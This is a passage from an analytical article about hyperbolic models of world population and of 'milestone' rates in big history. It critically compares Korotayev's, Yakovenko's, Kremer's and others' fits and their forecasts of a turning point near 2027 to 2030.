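### Korotayev's version and the record since 1960

Korotayev simplifies the equation by setting the exponent to 1 and rounding the date to 2027. With a larger numerator, it becomes

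N = 215,000/(2027 − t),

where N is in millions. He compares this curve with estimates for the years 1000 to 1950 by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, and with United Nations figures for 1950 to 1970. The R² is 0.996.

The formula's date of 2027 is the 1960 result, rounded, so the good fit does not provide a second estimate of the date. As with the milestones, the curve has large errors in places despite its high R². It gives a population of 260 million in 1200, while McEvedy and Jones estimate 360 million.

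The table compares both versions of the equation with UN estimates, in billions of people.

| Year | 1960 equation | Korotayev's version | UN estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 12.6 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 30.7 | 7.9 |
| 13 November 2026 | Infinite | About 1,600 | About 8.3 |

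The last UN figure is approximate. Selecciones (2026) reported in February that UN data already put the population above 8.3 billion, and it is growing by roughly 70 million a year.

Writers disagree about when population left the curve. Korotayev dates the departure to the early 1970s, and *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) dates it to the late 1970s. In *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (Mapping Ignorance, 2026), MacEachern dates it to about 1993, halfway between the original doomsday article of 1960 and the date it predicted in 2026.

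Much of the disagreement comes from using different versions of the equation. Korotayev's curve starts slightly above the actual population, and the gap widens during the 1980s. The actual population was 8 per cent above the 1960 equation's figure in 1960 and about 13 per cent above it in 1970, and the equation did not catch up until about 1994. This is why *Science* could still publish an article titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in 1987 (listed by Umpleby in *Papers on World Population*).

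The percentage growth rate is a better guide because it does not depend on the numerator. On a hyperbola it equals 1/(t* − t), so it must keep rising. With a singularity in 2027, it should have been 1.5 per cent a year in 1960, 1.8 per cent in 1970, 3.7 per cent in 2000 and 14 per cent in 2020. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) points out that the actual rate peaked in the 1960s. It was then a little over 2 per cent and is now below 1 per cent. By this measure, hyperbolic growth was ending within a decade of the 1960 article's publication, about sixty years before the singularity date.

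This pattern of growth could not have lasted much longer in any case. For the population to grow by 14 per cent a year, every woman of childbearing age would need to have a baby about every 20 months.

### The demographic transition

Population stopped following the curve because of the demographic transition, which has now reached most of the world. Before the transition, birth and death rates are both high, and the population grows slowly. Death rates fall first, as medicine, sanitation and the food supply improve. Birth rates stay high for some decades, so the population grows very fast. Then birth rates fall too, and growth slows.

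In 1960 much of the world was in the middle stage, and von Foerster and colleagues assumed that the gap between births and deaths would keep widening. Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". This is a fair criticism of the equation, but the article itself urges people to have fewer children. According to Mapping Ignorance, the global birth rate is now slightly under half its 1960 level, which is about the cut the article called for.

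The world population is still growing, partly because people live longer and partly because the large generations born when birth rates were high are still having children. Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* (2026) reports that the UN expects the population to peak at 10.3 billion in the 2080s and then decline slowly. Women now have about one child fewer on average than in 1990, according to Space Daily's *We often assume humanity will keep multiplying* (2026).

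Korotayev describes the change as a switch from hyperbolic acceleration to a logistic slowdown, and dates the inflection point to 1973. This combines the end of the acceleration with the start of the slowdown, which became visible in absolute numbers only decades later. The percentage growth rate began to fall around 1973, but the number of people added each year rose from an average of about 75 million in the 1970s to between 84 and 88 million in each of the next four decades. The population therefore grew almost linearly for forty years, and the annual increase has dropped clearly below that range only in the 2020s.

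### Whether there was ever one hyperbola

The 1960 equation covers two thousand years, and Korotayev cites work that extends the same pattern back a million years or more. In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025), the physicist Victor Yakovenko tests this pattern against newer data, from 10,000 BC to 2023. He finds a hyperbola with a singularity near 2030, but only from about 1700.

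His method is to plot one divided by the population. If N = C/(t* − t), then

1/N = (t* − t)/C,

which is a straight line that falls to zero at the singularity date. This makes a hyperbola easy to recognise on ordinary axes, and any change in C or t* appears as a bend in the line. Yakovenko's plot has a sharp bend around 1700.

To describe growth before the bend, he adds an exponential term to the hyperbolic one:

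dN/dt = N/T + N²/C.

While the population is small, the first term is larger and growth is nearly exponential. As the population increases, the second term becomes larger and growth approaches a hyperbola. The best fit has T = 2,800 years, so the population at first took about three thousand years to triple. (The paper's abstract gives 2,080 years, apparently a misprint, since the abstract of Yakovenko's talk on the same work rounds the figure to 3,000.) Growth was close to exponential until about 3000 BC, then gradually became faster than exponential. The two terms became equal in 1191, at a population of 390 million.

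This early curve also has a singularity, in the year 3130. If growth had continued along it, the world would have about 0.8 billion people today. Instead, the data switch around 1693 to a much steeper curve of the same type, with a singularity in 2030. Yakovenko's constants imply that the population was growing by about half a million people a year just before the switch and by more than two million just after it.

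Yakovenko attributes the change in growth to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, citing a linear relation between population and atmospheric carbon dioxide from 1700 to 2000. The relation is real, but it is weak evidence of cause because more people would also burn more fuel. The change in growth itself is the stronger result. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* partly supports it, finding that the 1960 hyperbola best describes the first 290 years of the industrial era.

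A single hyperbola fits the longer record poorly. Korotayev's version gives 18 million people for 10,000 BC, four times the 4.5 million in Yakovenko's data. For AD 1 it gives 106 million, against about 190 million on Yakovenko's early curve. The population estimates for these dates are uncertain because they come from scattered evidence rather than counts. Yakovenko also uses six constants where Korotayev uses two, so his curves were bound to fit more closely. Even so, a fourfold jump in the speed of growth is too large to dismiss as a product of the extra constants.

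Over twelve thousand years, therefore, the percentage growth rate rose with the size of the population, as von Foerster and colleagues proposed. But the evidence does not support the claim that it rose along one curve toward one date. If Yakovenko is right, a demographer in 1600 with perfect data would have predicted a singularity in the fourth millennium. This undermines the example of the three rulers, in which Elizabeth I could have found the date to within 110 years, because she would have had to assume a curve that population had not yet begun to follow.

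Korotayev's milestone curve runs for billions of years with the same constants, through the origin of animals, farming and industry. The population curve with nearly the same singularity date lasted only from about 1700 to the 1960s, which weakens the parallel between them. Korotayev has a theory of why population and the rate of milestones should rise together. If they did, the jump in population growth around 1700 should have a counterpart in the milestones, but neither list has an obvious one. The Industrial Revolution lies almost exactly on the curve for the Modis–Kurzweil list.

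### How firm the date of 2030 is

Yakovenko writes that the current data "essentially confirm" the 1960 pattern, with the singularity moved by only a few years. The size of that shift is less certain than his finding about 1700, because the singularity's date depends on how he models the end of the hyperbola.

He assumes that the curve approaches its singularity and then bends away, so that population reaches a peak at the date where it would have become infinite. Near the peak, his formula is

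N = C/√((t* − t)² + τ²),

where τ sets the width of the peak. Far from the singularity date, τ makes almost no difference and the formula is a hyperbola. Close to it, τ keeps the denominator above zero. His best fit has τ = 32 years and a maximum of 8.23 billion people in 2030. The curve is symmetrical, so it falls as fast as it rose and returns to 5.8 billion by 2062.

World population passed that maximum about four years before the forecast date, while still growing by tens of millions a year. The World Bank figures that Yakovenko uses are slightly lower than the UN's, but the difference is too small to make the forecast correct. The formula also puts the highest percentage growth rate in 1998, about three decades after the actual peak.

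These failures matter for the date because the formula is Yakovenko's main reason for preferring 2030. He reports that the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette had tried three singularity dates on data up to 2000. The best exponents were 0.88 for 2030, 1.01 for 2040 and 1.14 for 2050, so an exponent of 1 corresponded most closely to 2040. Yakovenko agrees that 2040 and 2050 fit reasonably well up to 2000, but he rejects them because his formula cannot then match the years after 2000, an objection that holds only if the formula is right.

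His date for the end of hyperbolic growth has a similar problem. He places it after 2000, but with his own constants the hyperbola gives 8.5 billion people for 2000, when there were 6.2 billion. Its figure for 1990 is already 19 per cent too high.

He does offer a good reason why the hyperbola had to fail decades before its singularity date. On a hyperbola, the time over which population grows substantially equals the time remaining until the singularity. Once that time is as short as a human lifetime, growth is limited by the pace at which people are born, grow up and die. This would explain why the hyperbolic pattern ended in the second half of the twentieth century, fifty or sixty years before the singularity date, without giving the year 2027 itself any special role.

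### Other dates and the impression of convergence

Korotayev calls the singularity dates of 2029, 2027 and 2027 "almost entirely identical". Other calculations from population and economic data give a wider spread.

One of them does agree closely. In 1975 the astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner calculated that the singularity would come about 54 years after 1972, which again gives 2026, according to *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications* (2018). But this date is hardly independent. On a hyperbola, the time remaining is a constant C divided by the current population. A population of 3.7 billion and a C of 200 billion, close to the 1960 value, give 54 years.

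Sergei Kapitza, whose periods of human history Panov used, modelled the end of hyperbolic growth by assuming that population would level off. According to Yakovenko, Kapitza first placed the centre of the transition, where the hyperbola would have become infinite, around 2007 and later moved it to 2000. Studies that followed the 1960 article also differed on the exponent, reporting values from 0.7 to 1, so the 0.99 that Korotayev compares with his own 1.003 and 1.01 is one of several estimates.

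The largest discrepancy comes from world GDP, the total value of what the world produces. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) finds that from AD 1 to 1973 it followed a quadratic hyperbola,

GDP = C/(t* − t)².

The singularity date of this curve is 2005. Korotayev's 2018 article mentions the quadratic growth of GDP and its end in 1973, but leaves the 2005 date out of the comparison.

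A squared hyperbola makes sense for GDP if population and output per person both grew hyperbolically, because GDP is the product of the two. The product is an exact square only if both have the same singularity date, which would then also be GDP's date. But the fitted dates for population and GDP are about 22 years apart, even though the two datasets cover nearly the same two thousand years.

The two fits could both be sound despite the gap, because estimates of GDP before 1800 are even rougher than those of population, and an error of two decades is normal for this kind of calculation. But the same margin of error applies to the dates that agree. The milestone lists are compatible with singularities from about 2003 to 2051, a range that includes Korotayev's date of 2027, the 2005 date from world GDP and the 2040 date best supported by Johansen and Sornette's figures.

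## Why population and the milestone rate might follow the same curve

Korotayev begins his case for linking population to the milestones by raising a difficulty. The two curves have the same formula, but matching them means comparing a quantity, the number of people alive, with a rate, the number of milestones per year.

Korotayev gives the equations for population and the milestone rate in an appendix to his 2018 article. He writes n for the number of milestones so far, which he treats as an index of the planet's complexity. A, C₁ and C₂ are constants.

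| | Population | Milestones |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | N = C₂/(t* − t) | n = A − C₁ ln(t* − t) |
| Rate of increase | dN/dt = C₂/(t* − t)² | dn/dt = C₁/(t* − t) |

When the time remaining before the singularity date falls from 1,000 years to 100, population and the milestone rate both grow tenfold. The number of people added each year grows a hundredfold, while the number of milestones goes up by only two or three. Korotayev therefore needs to explain why the size of the population should grow in proportion to the rate of milestones.

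### From population to milestones

His reason is that population seems to multiply by about the same factor between each milestone and the next. If that factor is α, then

N = kα^n,

where k is a constant. Each milestone adds one to n but multiplies N, so the number of milestones behaves like a logarithm of population. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

n = (ln N − ln k)/ln α.

If population follows the hyperbola N = C₂/(t* − t), then ln N = ln C₂ − ln(t* − t), and so

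n = [ln C₂ − ln k − ln(t* − t)]/ln α.

Only the last term in the brackets changes with time. Differentiating leaves

dn/dt = (1/ln α)/(t* − t).

This is the milestone curve, with the same singularity date as population and a numerator of 1/ln α. The constant C₂, which sets the size of the population, no longer appears.

The intervals between milestones shrink by the same factor α. Suppose that population triples between milestones and that the singularity date is 2027. On a hyperbola, population triples whenever the time remaining until the singularity falls to a third, for example from 900 years to 300 and then to 100. The milestones would come in 1127, 1727 and 1927, with gaps of 600 and 200 years. The gap shrinks to a third as the population triples, so the milestone rate triples too.

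Korotayev wrote this version because he found Alexey Fomin's original explanation hard to follow, though not wrong. He credits the underlying pattern to Kapitza. In Korotayev (2020), *О взаимосвязи между формулой увеличения планетарной сложности и уравнением гиперболического роста численности*, an article on this link, he calls N = kα^n "Kapitza's relation" because Kapitza had reported a roughly constant population multiple in 1996.

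### Fomin's test

Fomin checked the relation on the human part of Panov's list. According to Korotayev, Fomin found that population grew by an average factor of about 2.8 from one milestone to the next, and that the intervals between milestones shrank by a similar average factor. Both averages lay between 2.5 and 2.8, close to the 2.67 that Panov had calculated for his whole list.

The latest milestones match less closely. The table uses round population figures of 0.46 billion for 1500, 1.2 billion for 1835, 2.5 billion for 1950 and 5.4 billion for 1991.

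| Step | Population multiple | Gap after the first milestone | Gap after the second | Interval ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1500 to 1835 | 2.6 | 335 years | 115 years | 2.9 |
| 1835 to 1950 | 2.1 | 115 years | 41 years | 2.8 |
| 1950 to 1991 | 2.2 | 41 years | – | – |

All the ratios are between 2 and 3, which is a fairly good fit for such a simple rule. But the intervals shrink faster than the population grows in both steps that can be compared. From 1500 to 1950, the population grew 5.4-fold and the milestone rate grew 8.2-fold. Uncertainty about the population in 1500 affects only the first row, where estimates from 0.43 to 0.54 billion would give a multiple from 2.2 to 2.8.

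Over the longer period from the start of agriculture to 1950, the discrepancy reverses. World population started at about 5 million and multiplied by about 2.8 per milestone, while the intervals between milestones shrank by an average factor of only 2.2. If the calculation starts with the Neanderthals instead, the interval average rises to 2.6, which is inside Fomin's range. The close agreement between his two averages therefore depends partly on when the human period is taken to begin.

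If population follows a hyperbola and multiplies by a constant factor between milestones, the intervals between milestones must shrink by that same factor. Any two of the population hyperbola, the constant factor and the milestone hyperbola, with the same singularity date, imply the third, so finding all three together is less surprising than it looks.

The choice of milestones may also have contributed to the similarity between the curves. Panov took his human milestones partly from Kapitza's periods of history, which Kapitza studied as part of his work on population growth. Kapitza's relation was therefore to some extent already built into Panov's list. A test on a list compiled without population in mind would be more convincing.

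Korotayev reports a similar result for Grinin's more finely divided list of technological transitions. Population grows by a factor of about 1.6 from one entry to the next, and the intervals between entries shrink by roughly the same factor. But Grinin is Korotayev's co-author, and a stricter test would need a list compiled by an outsider.

### More people, more inventions

The derivation shows that the two curves are compatible, but not why population would multiply by a constant factor. Korotayev attributes this to a feedback between population and technology. He takes the explanation from several earlier researchers, above all the economist Michael Kremer, who published a theory of population and technical change in 1993.

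Kremer argued that a larger population contains proportionally more people "lucky or smart enough to come up with new ideas". An invention takes the same resources to make however many people use it, so a larger population gains more from each inventor's work. If the share of resources devoted to research stays the same, the percentage growth rate of technology should be proportional to population. Better technology then allows the Earth to support more people, who make more inventions.

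A short calculation shows why this produces a hyperbola. Let K be the number of people that current technology can support. If K grows at a percentage rate proportional to population, then

dK/dt = γNK,

where γ is a constant. For most of history, population could grow much faster than technology improved, so it stayed close to the limit and N was nearly equal to K. Replacing K with N gives

dN/dt = γN²,

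whose solution is the population hyperbola.

Golosovsky's *Hyperbolic Growth of the Human Population* derives the equation this way and shows where it fails. As the singularity approaches, the limit rises faster than the population can, because people can only reproduce so fast. Growth then becomes exponential at the highest rate that births allow, so the population never becomes infinite under the feedback that explains the hyperbola. But actual growth slowed because birth rates fell, well before people were reproducing as fast as they could.

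The feedback also explains why population, a quantity, can follow the same curve as the milestone rate. If each milestone multiplies the power of technology by the same factor α, the percentage growth rate of technology is ln α times the milestone rate. In Kremer's theory, that growth rate is proportional to population, so the milestone rate must be too.

This works only if the milestones are technological breakthroughs. Korotayev says they correspond to such breakthroughs "rather closely" in human history, but admits that the milestone rate is an imperfect measure of technological growth. The steam engine and agriculture clearly allowed the Earth to support more people. It is much harder to say this of the fall of the western Roman Empire or the collapse of the communist bloc, which mark the start and end of intervals in Panov's list just as the technological entries do.

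Korotayev compared the milestone rate in Panov's list with Kremer's population estimates and found a correlation of 0.997, where 1 would mean that the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. He expected even the theory's originators to be "a bit surprised" by such strong support. For Grinin's list, the correlation is 0.992.

These figures are weaker evidence than they appear. Both series rise so steeply that the last one or two points largely determine the correlation. If the milestone rate had grown with the square of population, contrary to the theory, the correlation at Panov's dates would still have been about 0.97. The line that Korotayev fitted to Grinin's list shows the same problem:

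milestone rate = 0.00002N − 0.001,

with N in millions. It gives a negative rate whenever the population is below about 50 million, as it was for most of the 10,000 years the test covers. Korotayev also plots the data on double-logarithmic axes, where the early points count for more, but the correlations he emphasises come from ordinary scales.

Malkov, in *About the Singularity in Biological and Social Evolution*, proposes a rival explanation in which the feedback is temporary. A revolutionary innovation opens up new ecological niches and sets off a burst of hyperbolic growth. Constraints then slow the growth, and change is gradual for a long period until the next breakthrough. In this account, history contains many short hyperbolas. That fits the abrupt change in population growth around 1700 better than a single feedback of constant strength does, but it doesn't explain why the whole series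 of milestones points to one date.

### Whether the two patterns are the same

Bellina and colleagues write that Korotayev's work "mistakenly" equates the two hyperbolic patterns. They model population growth with pairs, because reproduction takes two people. A population of N contains N(N − 1)/2 possible pairs, which is close to N²/2 when N is large, so growth is proportional to N². Their milestone model allows combinations of every size. One hyperbola describes the number of people and the other describes the milestone rate, and they conclude that different processes must produce them.

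Korotayev's appendix, written several years earlier, already contains most of a reply. It concedes the difference between the quantity and the rate and then connects them through N = kα^n. The same step turns one of Bellina and colleagues' models into the other. Their milestone equation is approximately

dn/dt = νe^(βn),

where ν and β are constants. If β equals ln α, then e^(βn) is N/k, and differentiating N = kα^n gives

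dN/dt = βN × dn/dt = (βν/k)N².

This has the same form as their population equation. The difference in form therefore doesn't prove a difference in process. Similarly, an earthquake's energy and its magnitude, which is a logarithm of energy, are two measures of the same event.

The pair model also describes human reproduction poorly. It implies that doubling the population would quadruple the number of births, which would require people to have more children because they had more possible partners. With the constant Bellina and colleagues estimated, a population of 8 billion would grow by about 120 million people a year. That is 60 per cent more than the actual average of 75 million between 2020 and 2023, though they consider the two figures consistent. Kremer's feedback also makes growth proportional to N², but for a more believable reason.

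Still, the algebra shows only that the processes could be the same. If population and milestones had different singularity dates, the ratio of population to the milestone rate would change over time, and N = kα^n could not hold exactly. Bellina and colleagues obtain 2084 for population, and 2058 and 2016 for the two milestone lists. Their population date deserves little weight, because they made the curve pass through the 2020 figure, long after growth had stopped being hyperbolic. But the true dates are too uncertain for us to assume they are equal.

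### The four billion years before people

The most serious gap in the explanation is that it cannot account for the milestones before humans existed. Korotayev presents one curve for the whole history of life, but half of Panov's 20 milestones are at least 400,000 years old, and inventors cannot have caused the oxygen crisis or the rise of the mammals. In the appendix he is careful to claim the link only for the "social phase" of history. His larger claim, that one regularity covers billions of years, therefore needs a second cause that happened to produce the same curve before there were people.

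There are two possible explanations. Fomin stated his theorem for "evolutionary units", a term that covers organisms as well as people. In *Modeling of Biological and Social Phases of Big History*, Grinin, Markov and Korotayev propose a biological feedback similar to the one between population and technology. As the number of kinds of organism increases, ecological communities become more complex and stable, which allows still more kinds to survive.

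The biological feedback is a reasonable hypothesis about diversity, but it only partly fills the gap. The fossil evidence for hyperbolic growth in diversity covers roughly the last 540 million years, whereas Panov's list begins 4 billion years ago. The diversity of life would also have to multiply by about the same factor between biological milestones as population does between human ones, since α sets the numerator of the curve. Neither feedback requires this. The singularity dates would not have to match closely, though, because milestones that old barely affect the fitted date.

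### Two versions of the link after 1970

Korotayev could state the link between population and the milestone rate in two equivalent ways while population followed a hyperbola. One is that the milestone rate is proportional to population, as Kremer's theory implies. The other is that population multiplies by a constant factor between milestones, which makes the milestone rate proportional to population's percentage growth rate. On a hyperbola, the percentage growth rate is proportional to population, so the two versions agree. Since the early 1970s, population has kept rising while its percentage growth rate has fallen, so the first version now implies a rising milestone rate and the second a falling one.

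If the milestone rate is proportional to population, the gap between milestones should have shrunk from the 41 years that began in 1950, when there were 2.5 billion people, to about 12 years at today's 8.3 billion. If population must instead grow by a factor of 2.5 after 1991, the next milestone would come when it reaches 13.5 billion. The UN expects population to peak at 10.3 billion, so that milestone would never come.

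The AI milestone that Modis dates to 2023 fits neither version well. Population had grown only 1.4-fold since his previous milestone, in 1995, much less than the constant multiple requires. The 28-year gap is shorter than the one before it, but about 40 per cent longer than a rate proportional to population would imply.

Korotayev recognises that the link cannot continue unchanged. He expects the end of hyperbolic population growth to radically change how complexity and technology develop, and says researchers have yet to study the new pattern. The derivation does not determine that pattern, because it assumes hyperbolic population growth, which has ended.

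## The argument that the dates mark a slowdown

Korotayev doesn't expect anything dramatic to happen in 2027 or 2029. He treats world population as a precedent for the milestones, because it grew along a similar curve and has already left it. His argument has five steps:

1. The milestone rate and world population grew along curves of the same form, with singularity dates no more than two years apart.
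2. Population never came close to infinity. It left its curve in the early 1970s, decades before the singularity date, and its growth began to slow.
3. The two curves describe two aspects of one process, so the milestone rate should also leave its curve and slow down.
4. The singularity dates are therefore signs of an inflection point, not of an explosion in technology.
5. Population turned decades ahead of its date, so the slowdown in milestones has already begun.

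Korotayev writes that von Foerster and colleagues did discover a singularity in population history, in the sense of a period when an old trend gives way to its opposite.

The argument leaves some doubt about when the slowdown begins. World population left its curve in about 1973, 54 years before the curve's singularity date of 2027. The same gap would put the start of the slowdown in the milestone rate at 1973 for Panov's list and 1975 for the Modis–Kurzweil list. But Korotayev's summary and conclusion describe the singularity dates as an inflection point after which evolution "will begin to slow down", which would put it in the late 2020s. Only the 1970s date follows from the comparison with population. The later date would require an explanation of why the milestone rate kept rising for half a century after population had left its curve.

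### Other proposed turning points

Korotayev cites several authors who also see a turning point near the present, though for different reasons.

Modis thinks complexity is peaking now and supports this with an analogy from physics. When cream is poured onto coffee, the separate layers and the final mixture are both easy to describe, but the swirls in between are complex. Entropy, roughly the degree of disorder, rises throughout, while complexity rises and then falls. Modis treats complexity as the speed at which entropy increases, so an S-shaped curve for entropy gives a bell-shaped one for complexity.

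The coffee analogy explains why complexity might peak, but not when, because the coffee could be at any stage of mixing. The analogy is also loose, because an undisturbed cup becomes uniform, whereas the Earth constantly receives energy from the Sun. Modis concedes that the relation between entropy and complexity does not hold rigorously in all cases.

David LePoire, who co-edited the Springer volume on the singularity with Korotayev, argues from practical limits in *Potential Economic and Energy Indicators of Inflection in Complexity*. He divides the past into three phases, life, humans and civilisation, which began about five billion, five million and five thousand years ago. If the series continued, the next two phases would last five years and then two days. Nobody could develop and test a new technology in two days, let alone adapt a society to it, so the series cannot continue.

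LePoire expects the accelerating trend to level off into a logistic curve because energy is becoming more expensive, natural resources are becoming scarcer, and repairing environmental damage takes a growing share of investment. He also argues that fundamental discoveries in physics, which he regards as the source of most new technology, are becoming rarer. When he sorted a list of these discoveries into 12 subfields and fitted logistic curves, the fastest progress came around 1925, the time of quantum mechanics and general relativity.

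Not all of his indicators pointed to a slowdown. He expected the productivity of rich and poor regions to converge once inventions spread faster than the leading countries could produce new ones, but the leaders' advantage was still growing. His conclusion is milder than Korotayev's. He writes that change will continue but stop accelerating, and that half of the discoveries are still to come at the inflection point of a logistic curve. Since there have been three phases so far, he suggests there could be three more. If they mirrored the earlier ones in length, the first would last about five thousand years and the last about five billion.

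LePoire's related model, in *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History*, links each phase to a way of processing information, first genes, then brains, then writing. This model could just as well support a forecast of continued acceleration. Each phase brought faster change than the one before, and if a new way of processing information starts a new phase, computers are an obvious candidate for the fourth.

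Sergey Grinchenko's *Meta-evolution of Nature System* (2006) describes nature as nested levels, such as cells, organisms and ecosystems. The parts at each level try out changes quickly, and the level above responds more slowly with a signal that amounts to "comfort" or "discomfort". Engineers use similar search procedures, which work well when neighbouring levels differ in speed by a factor of 10 to 20. Grinchenko takes his factor of 15.15 (e to the power e) from an earlier study of biological development. He uses his model to calculate when new levels should form. The model has 22 levels for human history, and humanity has reached about eight of them.

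According to Korotayev, Grinchenko calculated a singularity date of 1981 and regards the time since then as a period of slowing. The date is less exact than it looks, because Grinchenko did not estimate the factor of 15.15 from historical dates, and he describes his calculated times as ideal values that can differ considerably from the real ones.

Korotayev says that Grinchenko's singularity date of 1981 agrees very well with his own turning point of 1973, when world population and GDP began to depart from hyperbolic growth. But Korotayev's argument depends on the turning point coming decades before the singularity, so Grinchenko's 1981 corresponds to the singularity dates of 2027 and 2029, not to 1973.

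| Author | Date | What happens then |
|---|---|---|
| LePoire | About 1925 | Discovery in fundamental physics is at its fastest |
| Korotayev | 1973 | World population and GDP begin to leave their hyperbolas |
| Grinchenko | 1981 | Calculated singularity, followed by a slowdown |
| Modis, original list | About 1990 (2000 according to Korotayev) | Complexity added per milestone peaks |
| Modis, human milestones only | About 2020 | Complexity added per milestone peaks |
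| Korotayev | 2027–2029 | Singularity dates of the two lists |

These dates span a century and refer to different things. They show that several people expect a slowdown, but they hardly confirm one another.

### Continued acceleration or a fork in the road

Kurzweil expects the acceleration to continue, though he accepts that individual technologies follow S-shaped curves and run into limits. In his 2001 essay, he argued that when one approach is nearly exhausted, engineers find another, as they did when transistors replaced vacuum tubes and integrated circuits replaced separate transistors. On this view, a slowdown in one technology is a normal part of a larger acceleration.

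Kurzweil and LePoire therefore both build their forecasts from S-shaped curves, but they disagree about whether the whole series of curves also has a ceiling. Milestones up to the 1990s cannot settle this, because their rising rate is consistent with both views.

Korotayev's argument does little to weaken Kurzweil's forecast, which never required an infinite rate. Proving that the milestone rate cannot become infinite in 2029 does not rule out a continued rise.

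Akop Nazaretyan, who worked at the same Moscow institute as Korotayev, agreed that the trend has to break but did not expect a gradual slowdown. In *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle* (2017), he predicts a "polyfurcation" around the middle of the century, a point at which history can take any of several paths. Civilisation could decline until the Earth is as lifeless as the Moon. It could stabilise near its present complexity, though he thought this would only postpone a collapse. It could also rise to a new level and spread its influence into space.

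The outcome, in Nazaretyan's view, depends on whether people's self-restraint keeps up with their power. He expressed this as a ratio:

internal stability = f₁(quality of cultural regulation)/f₂(technological potential),

where f₁ and f₂ are functions that he left unspecified. Societies with powerful weapons and weak restraint destroy themselves, so the survivors are those whose morals and institutions have caught up. He supported this with estimates that the share of people who die by violence has fallen over the millennia, even as weapons became deadlier. He had once put humanity's chance of surviving the twenty-first century at 50 per cent, but by 2017 he considered that too optimistic.

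Nazaretyan based the date on calculations that he attributed to Panov, Kurzweil and the Australian economist Graeme Snooks. Korotayev objected that Snooks had not calculated a singularity and that Kurzweil had not formally extrapolated the hyperbola. Panov's date was 2004, not mid-century, and he soon began studying how the growth of science and technology was slowing.

The correction removes Nazaretyan's mathematical support for a mid-century date. It doesn't refute his idea of a fork, which rests on his theory of power and restraint and could apply in any decade. Korotayev also goes too far when he says Nazaretyan takes the curve literally and expects growth to become orders of magnitude faster. Nazaretyan wrote in a 2017 article that evolution on Earth "cannot continue the algorithm it has followed". The two men agree on this but disagree about what comes next.

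### What a fitted curve can predict

The milestone rate must stop following the fitted hyperbola before the singularity date, but the curve does not show when this will happen or whether growth will then slow.

Adding a limit to Korotayev's equation shows why. Suppose the milestone rate, y, has a ceiling, K:

dy/dt = (y²/C)(1 − y/K).

While y is far below K, the second bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exactly hyperbolic. The rate rises fastest when y is two thirds of K, and after that its rise slows. This inflection point comes at one milestone every 30 years if the ceiling is one every 20 years, and at one every 18 months if the ceiling is one a year. The oldest milestones determine most of the curve's shape but contain almost no information about K. The most recent ones can rule out a very low ceiling, but can't distinguish between high ones.

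Bellina and colleagues make this objection about their own equations as well as Korotayev's. They think it reasonable to expect growth to slow in a world of finite resources, but external limits would cause that slowdown, and the equations include none. They therefore conclude that the singularity date is "practically unrelated to any constraints or deceleration". This objection is stronger than their claim that models with discrete time steps have no singularity, because it applies whether time is discrete or continuous.

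They also discuss a case where innovation through recombination did not produce a hyperbola. The number of United States patents has grown exponentially since about 1900. Earlier researchers explained this by adding an ageing process to the recombination model, which slows hyperbolic growth to exponential growth. The yearly number of inventions then keeps increasing, even though growth is no longer hyperbolic. Korotayev infers a long deceleration from the end of hyperbolic growth, but hyperbolic growth would also end if it became exponential.

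In *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity*, LePoire asks how close a system can get to its singularity date before it slows, and what might decide the timing. He imagines two alternative histories. In one, coal and oil never formed. He thinks events would have gone much the same way until the later nineteenth century, when a shortage of wood would have held back industry. In the other, cheap and safe nuclear power spread after the Second World War, and the acceleration might have continued for another step.

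These histories are speculative. In both of them and in our own, a curve fitted to the milestones up to 1850 would have given the same singularity date, although the slowdowns would have come at different times. LePoire suggests that the speed at which societies can absorb new technology may matter more than energy. Either way, the timing of the slowdown depends on facts that are not in the list of milestones.

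The match between the population and milestone curves doesn't solve this problem. Two quantities can grow along the same curve and then diverge, as an exponential and a logistic curve do. Korotayev has also become more cautious about what such fits prove. In his 2024 article, he fitted a hyperbola to events after the Big Bang, which grow further apart over time, and obtained an R² of 0.999996, which he concedes "seems too good". Each event is so much later than the one before that the gap between them nearly equals the time from the Big Bang to the later event, so the fit would be close for almost any such data. A weaker form of the same effect raises the R² of the fits to the two milestone lists.

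### The milestones after 1973

Korotayev says the curve describes the milestones accurately up to the present, but describes population only up to the early 1970s. If the milestone rate began to slow in the 1970s, one might expect the last points on the lists to fall below the curve. Yet the abstract of his 2024 article says the acceleration ended in the early 1970s, while the text still says the curve fits "between 4 billion BCE and the present".

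This is awkward for him but not a contradiction, because the lists could hardly show a slowdown that recent. Each has only one gap that extends past 1973, and that gap begins in 1950. If the milestone rate had stopped rising in 1973 and stayed level, the gap would be only slightly different, as the table shows.

| List | Gap after 1950 if the hyperbola continues | Gap if the rate stays level from 1973 | Actual gap |
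|---|---|---|---|
| Modis–Kurzweil | 38 years | 41 years | 45 years |
| Panov | 41 years | 45 years | 41 years |

The gap on the Modis–Kurzweil list is closer to what a constant rate would produce, while the gap on Panov's list matches continued acceleration. Both differences are small compared with the curves' typical error of about 20 per cent. The lists are therefore compatible with a slowdown from 1973, but they provide no evidence for one. Korotayev has to get that evidence from population data or from direct measurements of technology and the economy.

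The period since 1995 is a better test. If the Modis–Kurzweil list had kept following the 2029 curve, the next milestones would have come in about 2012, 2020 and 2024, with another due in 2026. Modis has added only one, AI in 2023. The 28-year gap before it is 1.7 times as long as the curve implies, a larger deviation than any in the original list, so by Modis's reckoning the milestones probably no longer follow the hyperbola.

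The 28-year gap is still much shorter than the 45-year gap before it, so the milestone rate has gone up, which is not a slowdown in the ordinary sense. The result also depends on Modis's choice of milestones, and he already expected complexity to peak. Someone who counted the smartphone or gene editing as a milestone would find a faster rate.

### Whether technology has to follow population

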